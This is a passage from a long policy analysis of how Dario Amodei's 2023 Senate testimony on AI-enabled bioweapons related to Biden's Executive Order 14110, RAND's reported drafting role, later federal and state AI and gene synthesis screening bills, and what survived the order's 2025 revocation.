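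Vice President Harris made the most prominent public statement about the biological danger. Two days after the signing, Semafor reported, she warned in a speech of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Semafor placed Amodei's testimony among similar warnings from OpenAI, RAND and an Oxford University researcher. Because the warnings were so similar, it is impossible to tell from Harris's words which of them had influenced her.

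The order had other outside contributors. Four days after the signing, Landers and Barr (2023) reported for ABC News, in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, that former President Barack Obama had helped, according to aides familiar with the work. Civil rights and labour groups had pressed the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing. Obama and these groups may or may not have contributed to the biological provisions, but they had contact with the White House that Senate witnesses do not automatically get.

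### RAND and the dispute over its role

RAND has the best-documented connection to the drafting. In December 2023 Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote that RAND had played a key role in the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised his article, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas gave more of the article's details in a letter to Matheny in 2024.

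In a letter dated 13 September 2024, Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, claimed that RAND had apparently had an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly Section 4, which contains most of the biological provisions (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico had reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts. He also wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order.

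RAND did not deny involvement. According to Cruz, its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz called an attempt to minimise it. DailyAI reported that Hiday had earlier told Politico that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it learns with policymakers. DailyAI went further than either side, writing that the work included "drafting the final documents". That is hard to reconcile with RAND's description, and even Politico's account, as Cruz relayed it, described drafts to help the White House.

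The disagreement is therefore about how much RAND wrote and how much of that stayed in the final order. Even by its own modest account, RAND was in direct contact with the drafters and offered suggestions for the text. No one has shown as direct a link between the hearing and the order.

Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who led RAND's work on technology and security policy, had made to another Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the signing. Such a match could mean that Alstott influenced the text, or that he was publicly recommending what the White House had already decided to do, possibly with his help. He was close to the process in both cases, but only the first would show that RAND changed the outcome.

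The letter was openly partisan. Cruz sent it less than eight weeks before a presidential election in which Harris was the Democratic candidate, and he presented the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans. Nothing in the biological provisions regulates what people may say, so this charge does not help explain them. His claims about RAND's drafting largely repeat Politico's reporting, so the two are not independent sources. He asked RAND for documents on its role and the names of everyone who had worked on the order, and such records would be much better evidence than the letter.

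### The money and the people

Cruz and Politico were also concerned about who funded RAND. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Politico reported those figures in an earlier investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy's page *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. The three grants total $26 million. Cruz put the year's total at $16 million, apparently leaving out the biosecurity grant, the one most relevant here.

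Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. One of Anthropic's four board members worked for Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president and had once been Amodei's roommate. In September 2023, between the hearing and the order, Matheny joined a five-member trust that oversees Anthropic.

Hiday replied that RAND has strict rules to stop funders influencing its conclusions, and that it had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts of interest and considered him a "financially disinterested trustee". Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, denied that money motivated the foundation or the people it funded. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like Anthropic more than small ones. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI principles in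 the Biden White House, thought that limits on who could work on risky AI would favour the companies already ahead.

The timing weakens the simplest version of the complaint, because Matheny gave his first Senate warning on 8 March, before any of the 2023 grants. But he already had a relationship with the foundation, which had given $55 million to CSET, which he founded, before its launch in 2019. As the Washington Examiner later put it, donors often choose to support people who already agree with them.

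The order created no licences for advanced AI, although some members of this circle had proposed them. In April 2023 Alstott sent colleagues in other policy groups a detailed licensing plan, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report. Matheny also recommended licensing to the House science committee. Others in the circle disagreed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licensing in June because it looked like "picking winners".

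In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used new records released under the Freedom of Information Act to describe how Matheny, while he was in the White House, had hired Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets universities and non-profit organisations lend staff to the government. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

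Despite the headline, the records the article describes are about a hiring arrangement. Matheny had left the White House sixteen months before Biden signed the AI order. The records help establish that Matheny, as head of RAND, knew the president's AI adviser well, which would have made it easy for RAND to get a hearing, but they do not show who wrote any clause of the order.

These connections also complicate the case for Amodei's influence. Politico found that Blumenthal's office employed an AI fellow who had come directly from OpenAI and was placed there by the Horizon Institute, which was set up with Open Philanthropy's money. Blumenthal's spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions. The hearing and the order could resemble each other because the same small group had worried about AI and biology for years and was talking to both Congress and the White House. In that case, each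 would have happened without the other.

### Anthropic's private briefings

Anthropic may have influenced the order through means other than the testimony. Before the hearing, the company had briefed government officials on its biological study and agreed to the White House commitments. Casagrande had also briefed the White House by then, though Bloomberg Law does not say whether he did so for Anthropic or independently.

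These contacts had several advantages over testimony. They came earlier, while officials were still deciding what the order should cover, and they could include details that Amodei would not discuss in public. They were also with the executive branch, which writes executive orders, rather than with senators.

It is unknown whether the officials in Casagrande's briefings were involved in the order. Some may have helped draft it, but nobody has shown that a particular clause resulted from what they saw.

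The effect of Amodei's earlier scientific work is better documented. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that probably the strongest technical signal of AI's importance was a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic. Scaling laws are regular relationships between the amount of computing and data used to train a model and how well it performs. Buchanan was explaining why he had pushed for controls on chips, not how anyone chose the order's reporting thresholds. Still, an adviser who believed that computing power drives AI progress would have found a threshold in arithmetic operations a natural way to decide which models to watch. On this evidence, Amodei's ideas had reached at least one senior adviser years before the Senate testimony.

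Unlike a private briefing, public testimony gives officials something to quote. A White House aide who had seen alarming results in confidence could have pointed to Amodei's sworn statement when another department asked why an AI order needed a section on biological weapons. No one has described such a conversation, but this is the most believable way the hearing could have helped.

### Would the order have been different without the hearing?

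The question can be put as a comparison of two probabilities. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the order would contain a given provision with the hearing, and $p_0$ the chance without it. If the hearing could only have helped, its share of the credit is:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p_1$ is 95 per cent. If $p_0$, the chance of the provision without the hearing, was 50 per cent, the hearing deserves about 47 per cent of the credit. If $p_0$ was already 90 per cent, the hearing's share is about 5 per cent. The order looks the same in both cases, so only events before 25 July can help to choose between them, and nearly all of those point to a high $p_0$.

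Even without the hearing, the White House would have been drafting an order, seven companies would have promised to test for biological risks, the health department would have been revising its screening guidance, and RAND would have been sending suggestions. The Senate would also have heard the warning that autumn, because Alstott would still have testified in September. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

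The hearing could still have protected the order's biological provisions from cuts, because senators from both parties took biological misuse seriously there. Long orders lose provisions as departments object to work they have no money for, and civil rights groups wanted the administration to concentrate on harms people were already suffering. But no account from inside the process mentions an attempt to remove the biological provisions. The hearing may also have affected their emphasis in ways nobody recorded, such as moving biology ahead of chemical or nuclear weapons, though the companies' promises had already listed it first.

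### A verdict for each provision

The grades below, from strongest to weakest, are documented influence, plausible reinforcement and no evidence. Documented influence would require a draft, a message or a drafter's statement linking the provision to the warning.

| Provision | Amodei's public testimony | Earlier private briefings by Anthropic or Casagrande |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Plausible reinforcement | Plausible reinforcement |
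| Reporting | Plausible reinforcement, but weak | Plausible reinforcement |
| Lower threshold for biological models | No evidence | No evidence |
| Gene synthesis screening | No evidence | Plausible reinforcement, but weak |

If the testimony shaped any part of the order, it was most likely the provisions on testing. But the commitments of 21 July had already covered testing, so the hearing can at most have strengthened a decision that was already likely. The private briefings are more likely to have influenced that decision because they came first and contained actual results.

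The order's reporting requirements are further from what he asked for. They look more like Matheny's March proposal to track powerful hardware, combined with the companies' promise to share information. The order may have required biological red-team results partly because Anthropic had shown officials that such results existed and were worth asking for.

The lower threshold for models trained on biological data has no visible connection with the hearing. Amodei proposed no threshold, and Bengio mentioned biological design tools but suggested no number. RAND is an obvious candidate for the source of the figure, given its reported part in Section 4, but no published account identifies who proposed it.

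The case for gene synthesis screening did not depend on Amodei's testimony, which did not mention it. Government advisers, the health department and academic researchers had all argued for screening before he testified. Sherwood-Randall explained it in terms of the step from a design to a physical object, and Casagrande's test tubes may have made that step more vivid to the officials who saw them.

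A dated draft of the order could change any of these grades. If a draft from early July already contained the biological clauses, the testimony could have had very little influence on them. A clause that first appeared in August, with a note citing the hearing, would count as documented influence. The public can request Biden's presidential records from January 2030, five years after he left office, although national security exemptions may keep the relevant drafts closed for longer.

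## What did Congress and the states do with the warning?

Amodei had asked Congress to make safety testing compulsory, but more than three years later it had not done so. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress dated 16 November 2026, reported that Congress had enacted no law giving the federal government broad powers over AI, in biology or more generally. Of the many proposals Congress had considered, the one that came closest to passing was about synthetic DNA, which Amodei had not mentioned.

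| Federal proposal | Sponsors | What it would do about biological risk | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act, July 2023 | Eshoo and Markey, Democrats | Require gene synthesis companies to screen | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Framework for an AI Act, September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley | Nothing specific; license powerful models | Not law |
| Framework on extreme risks, April 2024 | Romney and three others from both parties | License the largest models before release | Became a bill, which lapsed in January 2025 |
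| Senate AI roadmap, May 2024 | Schumer and three others from both parties | Fund work on AI-enhanced threats | Advice to committees |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, April 2025 | Salinas and McCormick | Develop voluntary screening standards | Passed the House, not law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal | Require developers to take part in federal testing | Not law |
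| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, January 2026 | Cotton and Klobuchar | Require screening, with penalties | In a Senate committee |
| H.R. 10197, August 2026 | Members of both parties | Improve the security of gene synthesis | In a House committee |

### From licences to compulsory testing

Senator Blumenthal raised biology more than any other senator at the hearing, but his office did not publicise Amodei's forecast. Its summary the next day, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, used headings such as election security, rogue AI and open models. The national security section covers which countries compete with the United States in AI. A pandemic virus appears once, in Blumenthal's question about an AI that acts on its own.

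Six weeks after the hearing, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for legislation. CSET lists its five pillars as licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. None of them is specifically about biology. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, describes the national security part as limits on exporting AI technology to adversaries.

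Licensing could still have dealt with biological misuse, because developers would have had to manage their models' risks and accept audits, which was close to what Amodei wanted. But the framework covered much more than dangerous models. According to *Oversight of AI*, an account of the plan by the law firm Crowell & Moring, private citizens would have been able to sue AI companies over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Each of these additions gave more people a reason to object. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but the framework did not lead to a law.

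Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed forums on AI, including the one for which Casagrande wrote his statement. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI and supported funding for agencies to assess and reduce AI-enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The roadmap did not include a bill and left the drafting to the Senate's standing committees, each of which controlled only part of the subject.

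Mitt Romney's proposal of April 2024 was the closest match to Amodei's warning. Romney, a Utah Republican, wrote it with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, and applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering. Developers would have had to tell the government about their plans for these models, protect them from theft and obtain a licence before release. Sellers of advanced chips would also have had to report large purchases.

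The plan's narrow scope removed most of what people disliked about the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, but it also left out most biological design tools. They would have been too small to need a licence because the plan lacked Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models. The senators turned the plan into a bill in December 2024. Romney retired from the Senate a few weeks later, and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. His recorded alarm about AI was a response to Jeff Alstott's September 2023 testimony, so if a hearing prompted the proposal, it was probably that one.

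Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and set a penalty of at least $1 million a day for anyone who released a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations without taking part. The programme would collect evidence on the likelihood of events such as a loss of control or adversaries using AI as a weapon. Officials would then recommend permanent rules to Congress.

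The bill would require developers to submit their models for testing but not to reach a particular score. This requirement is weaker than what Amodei had asked for, though it may suit the state of the science better, since nobody had yet agreed what a passing score should be. Of all the federal proposals, the bill is the most obviously connected to the July 2023 hearing, because the two senators who led the hearing wrote it and it would make testing compulsory. But they already wanted testing before Amodei testified, and the bill is mainly about dangers other than biological attacks.

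### Two ways to write a law on synthetic DNA

Some members of Congress were worried about AI and biology before ChatGPT was released. In a letter dated 25 October 2022, Representative Anna Eshoo urged the White House to address biosecurity risks caused by AI, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The paper also lists two gene synthesis bills from the week before the hearing. Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd introduced one on 18 July 2023, and Eshoo and Markey introduced the other, the screening bill described earlier, on 21 July.

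The later bills differ on whether companies must screen their orders. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would not require screening. Representatives Yadira Caraveo and Rich McCormick announced the first version in August 2024, and Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, reintroduced it with McCormick, a Georgia Republican, in April 2025. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) shows that the House passed it on 20 July 2026 under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority.

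The bill would require NIST to test how accurate screening is, work out how companies should protect their databases of dangerous sequences, and develop ways for them to show that their systems work. NIST would also bring companies, universities and non-profit groups together to agree on best practices. The bill authorises $5 million a year for five years, taken from money Congress had already authorised for NIST. It names AI as one of the risks for which NIST should develop guidance.

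The bill would not require companies to follow the standards NIST writes. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, told members that it "does not create a new regulatory regime". *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, published by the committee, describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, took the opposite approach in January 2026. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or machines for making them, to people in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening.

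Under the rules, companies would check each order against a government list of sequences of concern and verify the customer's identity. A company that sees only its own orders cannot tell when someone is splitting a purchase among several suppliers, so companies would also have a way to compare suspicious orders with each other without exposing customers' private information. Auditors would test the companies at random intervals, for example by posing as malicious customers. An individual who broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $500,000, and a company up to $750,000.

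The bill also contains concessions to industry. Universities and other institutions with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks. The Commerce Department would have to update the rules at least every two years.

A binding law would cover buyers whom the funding rules leave out. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States is done without federal money. The White House's screening policy of 5 November 2026 still applies only to federally funded buyers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit group that also works on biological threats.) Companies that sell only to private customers can therefore skip screening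 and undercut those that pay for it.

Klobuchar attended the July 2023 hearing, so she is a possible link between the testimony and this bill, but nothing she or Cotton published confirms it. The bill mentions neither AI nor the hearing, though it refers to the growing "ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences". Senator Cotton's office said in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) that the sponsors wanted to keep biotechnology from bad actors and replace outdated policies, and it didn't mention AI either. Supporters of the bill made the connection with AI. Rocco, writing for one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* that the bill responds to concerns about AI making it easier to design and acquire dangerous sequences.

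A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). In November NTI urged the sponsors and committee leaders to merge it with the Cotton–Klobuchar bill and to have the combined version also cover sales to foreign customers, which the Senate text omits.

### What a witness could tell Congress in December 2025

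The House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology on 17 December 2025, nearly two and a half years after Amodei testified. The witnesses included Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security who had worked at Google AI. Pannu (2025) gave the subcommittee 32 references in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*.

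Pannu named the tests she based her claims on and reported mixed results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about tacit knowledge, some language models outperformed expert virologists. On a benchmark of tasks such as operating laboratory robots, the best models did better than most human experts. But models fell short of experts on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and results on another benchmark showed that they were far from being able to do computational biology unaided.

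These are all tests of models and do not measure uplift, so part of 1a3orn's criticism of Anthropic's evidence could also be made of Pannu's. Unlike with Anthropic's evidence, a member of Congress could look up each test and hire someone to look for flaws in it.

Unlike Amodei, she also treated biological design tools as a separate danger from chatbots, and she thought that danger received too little attention. Developers were often releasing new design tools without basic safety assessments.

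Her five requests to Congress followed from that distinction:

- give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had replaced the US AI Safety Institute, authority to define which biological models are dangerous enough to need oversight
- pay CAISI to keep track of chatbots, AI agents and automated laboratories
- have OSTP write a framework for restricting access to a narrow set of biological data
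- make sure that the government's revision of laboratory safety rules covers organisms designed with AI
- pass a law on gene synthesis

Pannu and her colleagues had already drafted five levels of control for the data, ranging from open access to strict limits on data about the most dangerous properties of pathogens. A committee could have started drafting from these levels, but Bengio's 2023 recommendation was too brief for that.

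She was vaguer than Amodei about timing. He had said two to three years, while she wrote that models might play an increasing role in serious risks "in the coming years". Her testimony does not cite his. On company promises, it cites the White House's voluntary commitments of September 2023, and she reminded members that companies still had no federal duty to report the results of their safety tests.

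House members continued to gather information in 2026. On 9 September, Babin and McCormick asked the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation whether they needed new legal powers to deal with biological risks, including those from combining AI with biotechnology, according to the National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026). A week later, the House Science Committee held another hearing, *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026).

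### The AI companies' letter

On 3 June 2026 Amodei signed an open letter asking Congress to make gene synthesis screening mandatory, a request he had not made in 2023. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI also signed. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter, according to *Five Things* (2026), from the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense. HEAL Security's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials among the other signatories. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of the gene synthesis industry's consortium signed too.

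The letter raises much the same concern as Amodei's testimony. It warns of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons will "meaningfully erode". But it asks for checks on DNA orders, whereas Amodei had asked for controls on chips and tests of models.

Screening is also easy for AI companies to support, because the duties would fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, and AI developers would not have to change their models. The newsletter noted that OpenAI announced its own biodefence programme on the same day, and remarked that the companies were selling an antidote to their own poison. Its author still thought mandatory screening was obviously a good idea.

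In the same month as the letter, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency, so it would be unfair to treat the letter as that company's way of avoiding rules on AI. The Congressional Research Service describes the proposal alongside the letter. But rival companies and people who disagree about most AI policy supported the letter, and there was no comparable joint letter in favour of compulsory model tests.

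### The defence bill

Congress passed a biotechnology law, the BIOSECURE Act, in this period by attaching it to the annual bill that authorises defence spending. President Trump signed the bill for 2026 on 18 December 2025, the day after Pannu testified. The act stops federal agencies from buying equipment and services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and restricts recipients of federal money in similar ways. K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act* (2026) traces it to fears, unrelated to the misuse of chatbots, that foreign adversaries could use biotechnology companies to collect Americans' genetic data or gain influence over supply chains.

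The 2027 defence bill was unfinished in the autumn of 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which compared the two versions on 15 October, reports that the full House had passed one and the Senate Armed Services Committee the other. The House version includes a biosecurity clause, section 236, which would bar the Defense Department from funding research that could reasonably be expected to make potential pandemic pathogens more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The defence secretary could waive the ban for individual projects after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Fleetwood's hostile newsletter article, *'Waiver' in Defense Bill OK's More U.S. Military Gain-of-Function Experiments*, quotes the clause at length.

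That clause concerns laboratory accidents and the legacy of Covid-19 much more than AI. In mid-November, NTI was still asking for a separate bill on DNA screening in the next Congress, so it evidently did not expect the defence bill to settle the matter.

### California and New York

The states did more about AI models themselves. In August 2024, California's legislature passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill's list of "critical harms" began with the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, pay for outside audits, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

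Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection is fair for biological design tools, but it is a better argument for adding a lower threshold than for having no law.

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute to such a risk by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They can be fined up to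 $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, originally set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and again named biological weapons among the causes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. When it takes effect in January 2027, developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

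SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude harm from information that people could readily get from other sources, which answers one of the main objections to the 2023 evidence. In effect, the definition covers only cases where a model provides uplift, so a developer has to compare the model with those other sources, a comparison that was missing from Amodei's testimony.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a model to pass a government test before release, so the states did not meet Amodei's main request either. Their definitions resemble his warning, but by 2025 lawmakers could have taken the same idea from many other places, including company policies and the federal order.

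State legislators have also addressed DNA synthesis. Mehta and Hopkins list a California statute on the gene synthesis suppliers that the state's public universities use. It dates from August 2022, eleven months before the hearing. Bores introduced a screening bill in New York in January 2025, and Assemblymember Marc Berman introduced one in California in February 2026.

### Why alarm produced so little federal law

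Industry opposition probably hurt proposals to license AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though Anthropic said after it was amended that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. But opposition can hardly be the main reason the Cotton–Klobuchar screening bill stalled, because much of industry supported screening. Several gene synthesis companies endorsed the bill, and the heads of four leading AI developers asked for a law of that kind, yet it was still in committee more than nine months after its introduction. The endorsements do not prove that the whole industry agreed, since Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance better than small ones and may gain from it.

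Weak evidence does not explain it either. Licensing depends on how dangerous models are, and a senator who doubted Amodei's unpublished study had good reason to hesitate over it. Screening is worth having even if chatbots add nothing. The evidence had also become more specific by the time Pannu testified, with no visible effect on the pace of legislation. (The Congressional Research Service was still telling members in November 2026 that AI-generated biological designs might not work or pose any risk.)

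Disagreement over remedies fits the record better than the idea that Congress simply could not pass anything on biotechnology. Members of both parties accepted that dangerous DNA orders were a problem, but the House approved a bill that obliges no company to screen, and its supporters presented this as a virtue. Among the federal proposals, those that demanded less of American companies tended to get further. Licensing did not advance, compulsory screening reached committee, and voluntary standards passed one chamber. The BIOSECURE Act, which was aimed largely at foreign companies, became law. This pattern rests on only a few cases, and the standards bill had been around longer than the Cotton–Klobuchar bill.

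Committee boundaries made the disagreement harder to resolve. A Judiciary subcommittee heard Amodei's warning, but the Senate's mandatory screening bill went to the Commerce Committee, its House counterpart went to Energy and Commerce, and the standards bill went to the Science Committee. Mehta and Hopkins blame partisan and jurisdictional conflicts and a general decline in the number of bills Congress enacts. Even a popular proposal needs several committee chairs to support it at the same time, unless someone attaches it to a bill that Congress has to pass, as the BIOSECURE Act's sponsors did.

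The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it, counted 32 bipartisan bills containing its recommendations as of 1 August 2026 (NSCEB newsletter, 2026). Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on gene synthesis screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Five of the 18 are bills, none of which had become law, and most of the others are executive orders, reports, guidance and letters. Presidents of both parties kept issuing screening policies, which may have made a law seem less urgent.

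Any bill that has not passed when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. NTI wants the new Congress to pass a merged screening law early in its term and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. On that timetable, companies might not have a general legal duty to screen until early 2028, about four and a half years after Amodei testified.

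## What happened to the federal measures after January 2025?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of earlier directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions to federal agencies, but did not by itself cancel the guidance, grant terms and company routines that those instructions had already produced. Some of the biological measures therefore stopped that day, while others continued with an uncertain status.

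### What ended at once

The biggest loss was the requirement that AI companies report to the government. The Commerce Department was no longer instructed to collect training plans and biological red-team results, and it had not finished its reporting regulation. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the requirement, stayed in force, so a president could restore the requirement without congressional approval.

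The compute thresholds went too, and within a month there was a model that would have crossed one of them. On 19 February 2025 the non-profit Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia announced Evo 2, a biological design tool. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from a Washington think tank, calls it the largest biological AI model in the world at its release. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, gives its size as 40 billion parameters and its training as $2.25 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Against the order's thresholds for biological and general models, that gives:

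$$\frac{2.25 \times 10^{24}}{10^{23}} = 22.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{2.25 \times 10^{24}}{10^{26}} \approx \frac{1}{44}$$

Evo 2 used more than 22 times the computing threshold for reporting a biological model, but only about 1/44 of the general threshold. Under the order, the government could have demanded the results of any biological red teaming that Evo 2's developers had done. The developers might have disputed whether a non-profit institute counted as a "company", but Nvidia, which helped develop the model, certainly did. After 20 January, the developers could choose what to disclose.

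Evo 2's developers got a safety evaluation from Jassi Pannu, the physician who later testified to the House. But CSIS counts the Evo models among the few biological design tools with any safeguards, so the end of the reporting duty probably mattered more for other developers.

Some work inside government also lost its legal basis. The Department of Homeland Security no longer had to stress-test gene synthesis screening each year, nor did agencies have to review their data for security risks.

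### What carried on

The 2024 framework for gene synthesis screening was separate from the executive order and had already been added to grants and contracts. In November 2024, the Department of Energy told its grant officials to add the screening condition and, on the same day, sent contracting officers a matching clause for contracts that involve buying synthetic DNA. A term in a signed award remains until the agency changes it, regardless of what happens to the executive order that led to it.

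Technical work also continued at NIST, which still had a programme on screening synthetic DNA in the summer of 2026 and updated its page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, that August.

Suppliers had their own reasons to keep screening, since many had done it voluntarily for years. Two companies in the same corporate group left their screening statements online after the revocation. In September 2025, *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* still stated that one of them followed the 2024 framework. In July 2026, eighteen months after Executive Order 14110 was revoked, the other company's page, *Sequence Screening*, still described the industry's shared guidelines as designed to comply with it. Old web pages are weak evidence of how companies handle customers' orders, however. The first page also gives the wrong date for Biden's executive order, which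 suggests that nobody had checked the page carefully.

### Fifteen months without a replacement

The grace period for federally funded researchers was due to end on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

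Hopkins, who works at the same Johns Hopkins centre, reads Trump's new order as renewing the funding condition from Executive Order 14110 and adding enforcement. She gives 1 August 2025 as the due date for the revised framework. The administration missed it by fifteen months.

Laboratories and suppliers had to work out which rules applied in the meantime, and accounts differed. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, said on its website only that agencies "will revise or replace" the framework. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, from September 2026, treats the framework as already dropped and adds that the administration then largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity. NTI says the government did not replace the framework until November 2026. A laboratory that kept buying from suppliers with attestations was safe under any of these accounts, but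 one that stopped could also have found some support for its decision.

The uncertainty was greatest around the framework's second stage, due on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to look for more than matches to lists of regulated agents and toxins. CSIS counts 63 entries on the main federal list and about 150 with export controls included. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that the government had still not issued the promised guidance on the wider search.

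There was also little to stop a supplier from ignoring the rules. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack argued from inside the industry that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn a customer away. He called the existing arrangement useful but "largely an honor system". The 2024 framework had the same weakness, which gave the Trump administration a reasonable case for replacing it but does not explain why the replacement took so long.

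### Who was left to write the policy

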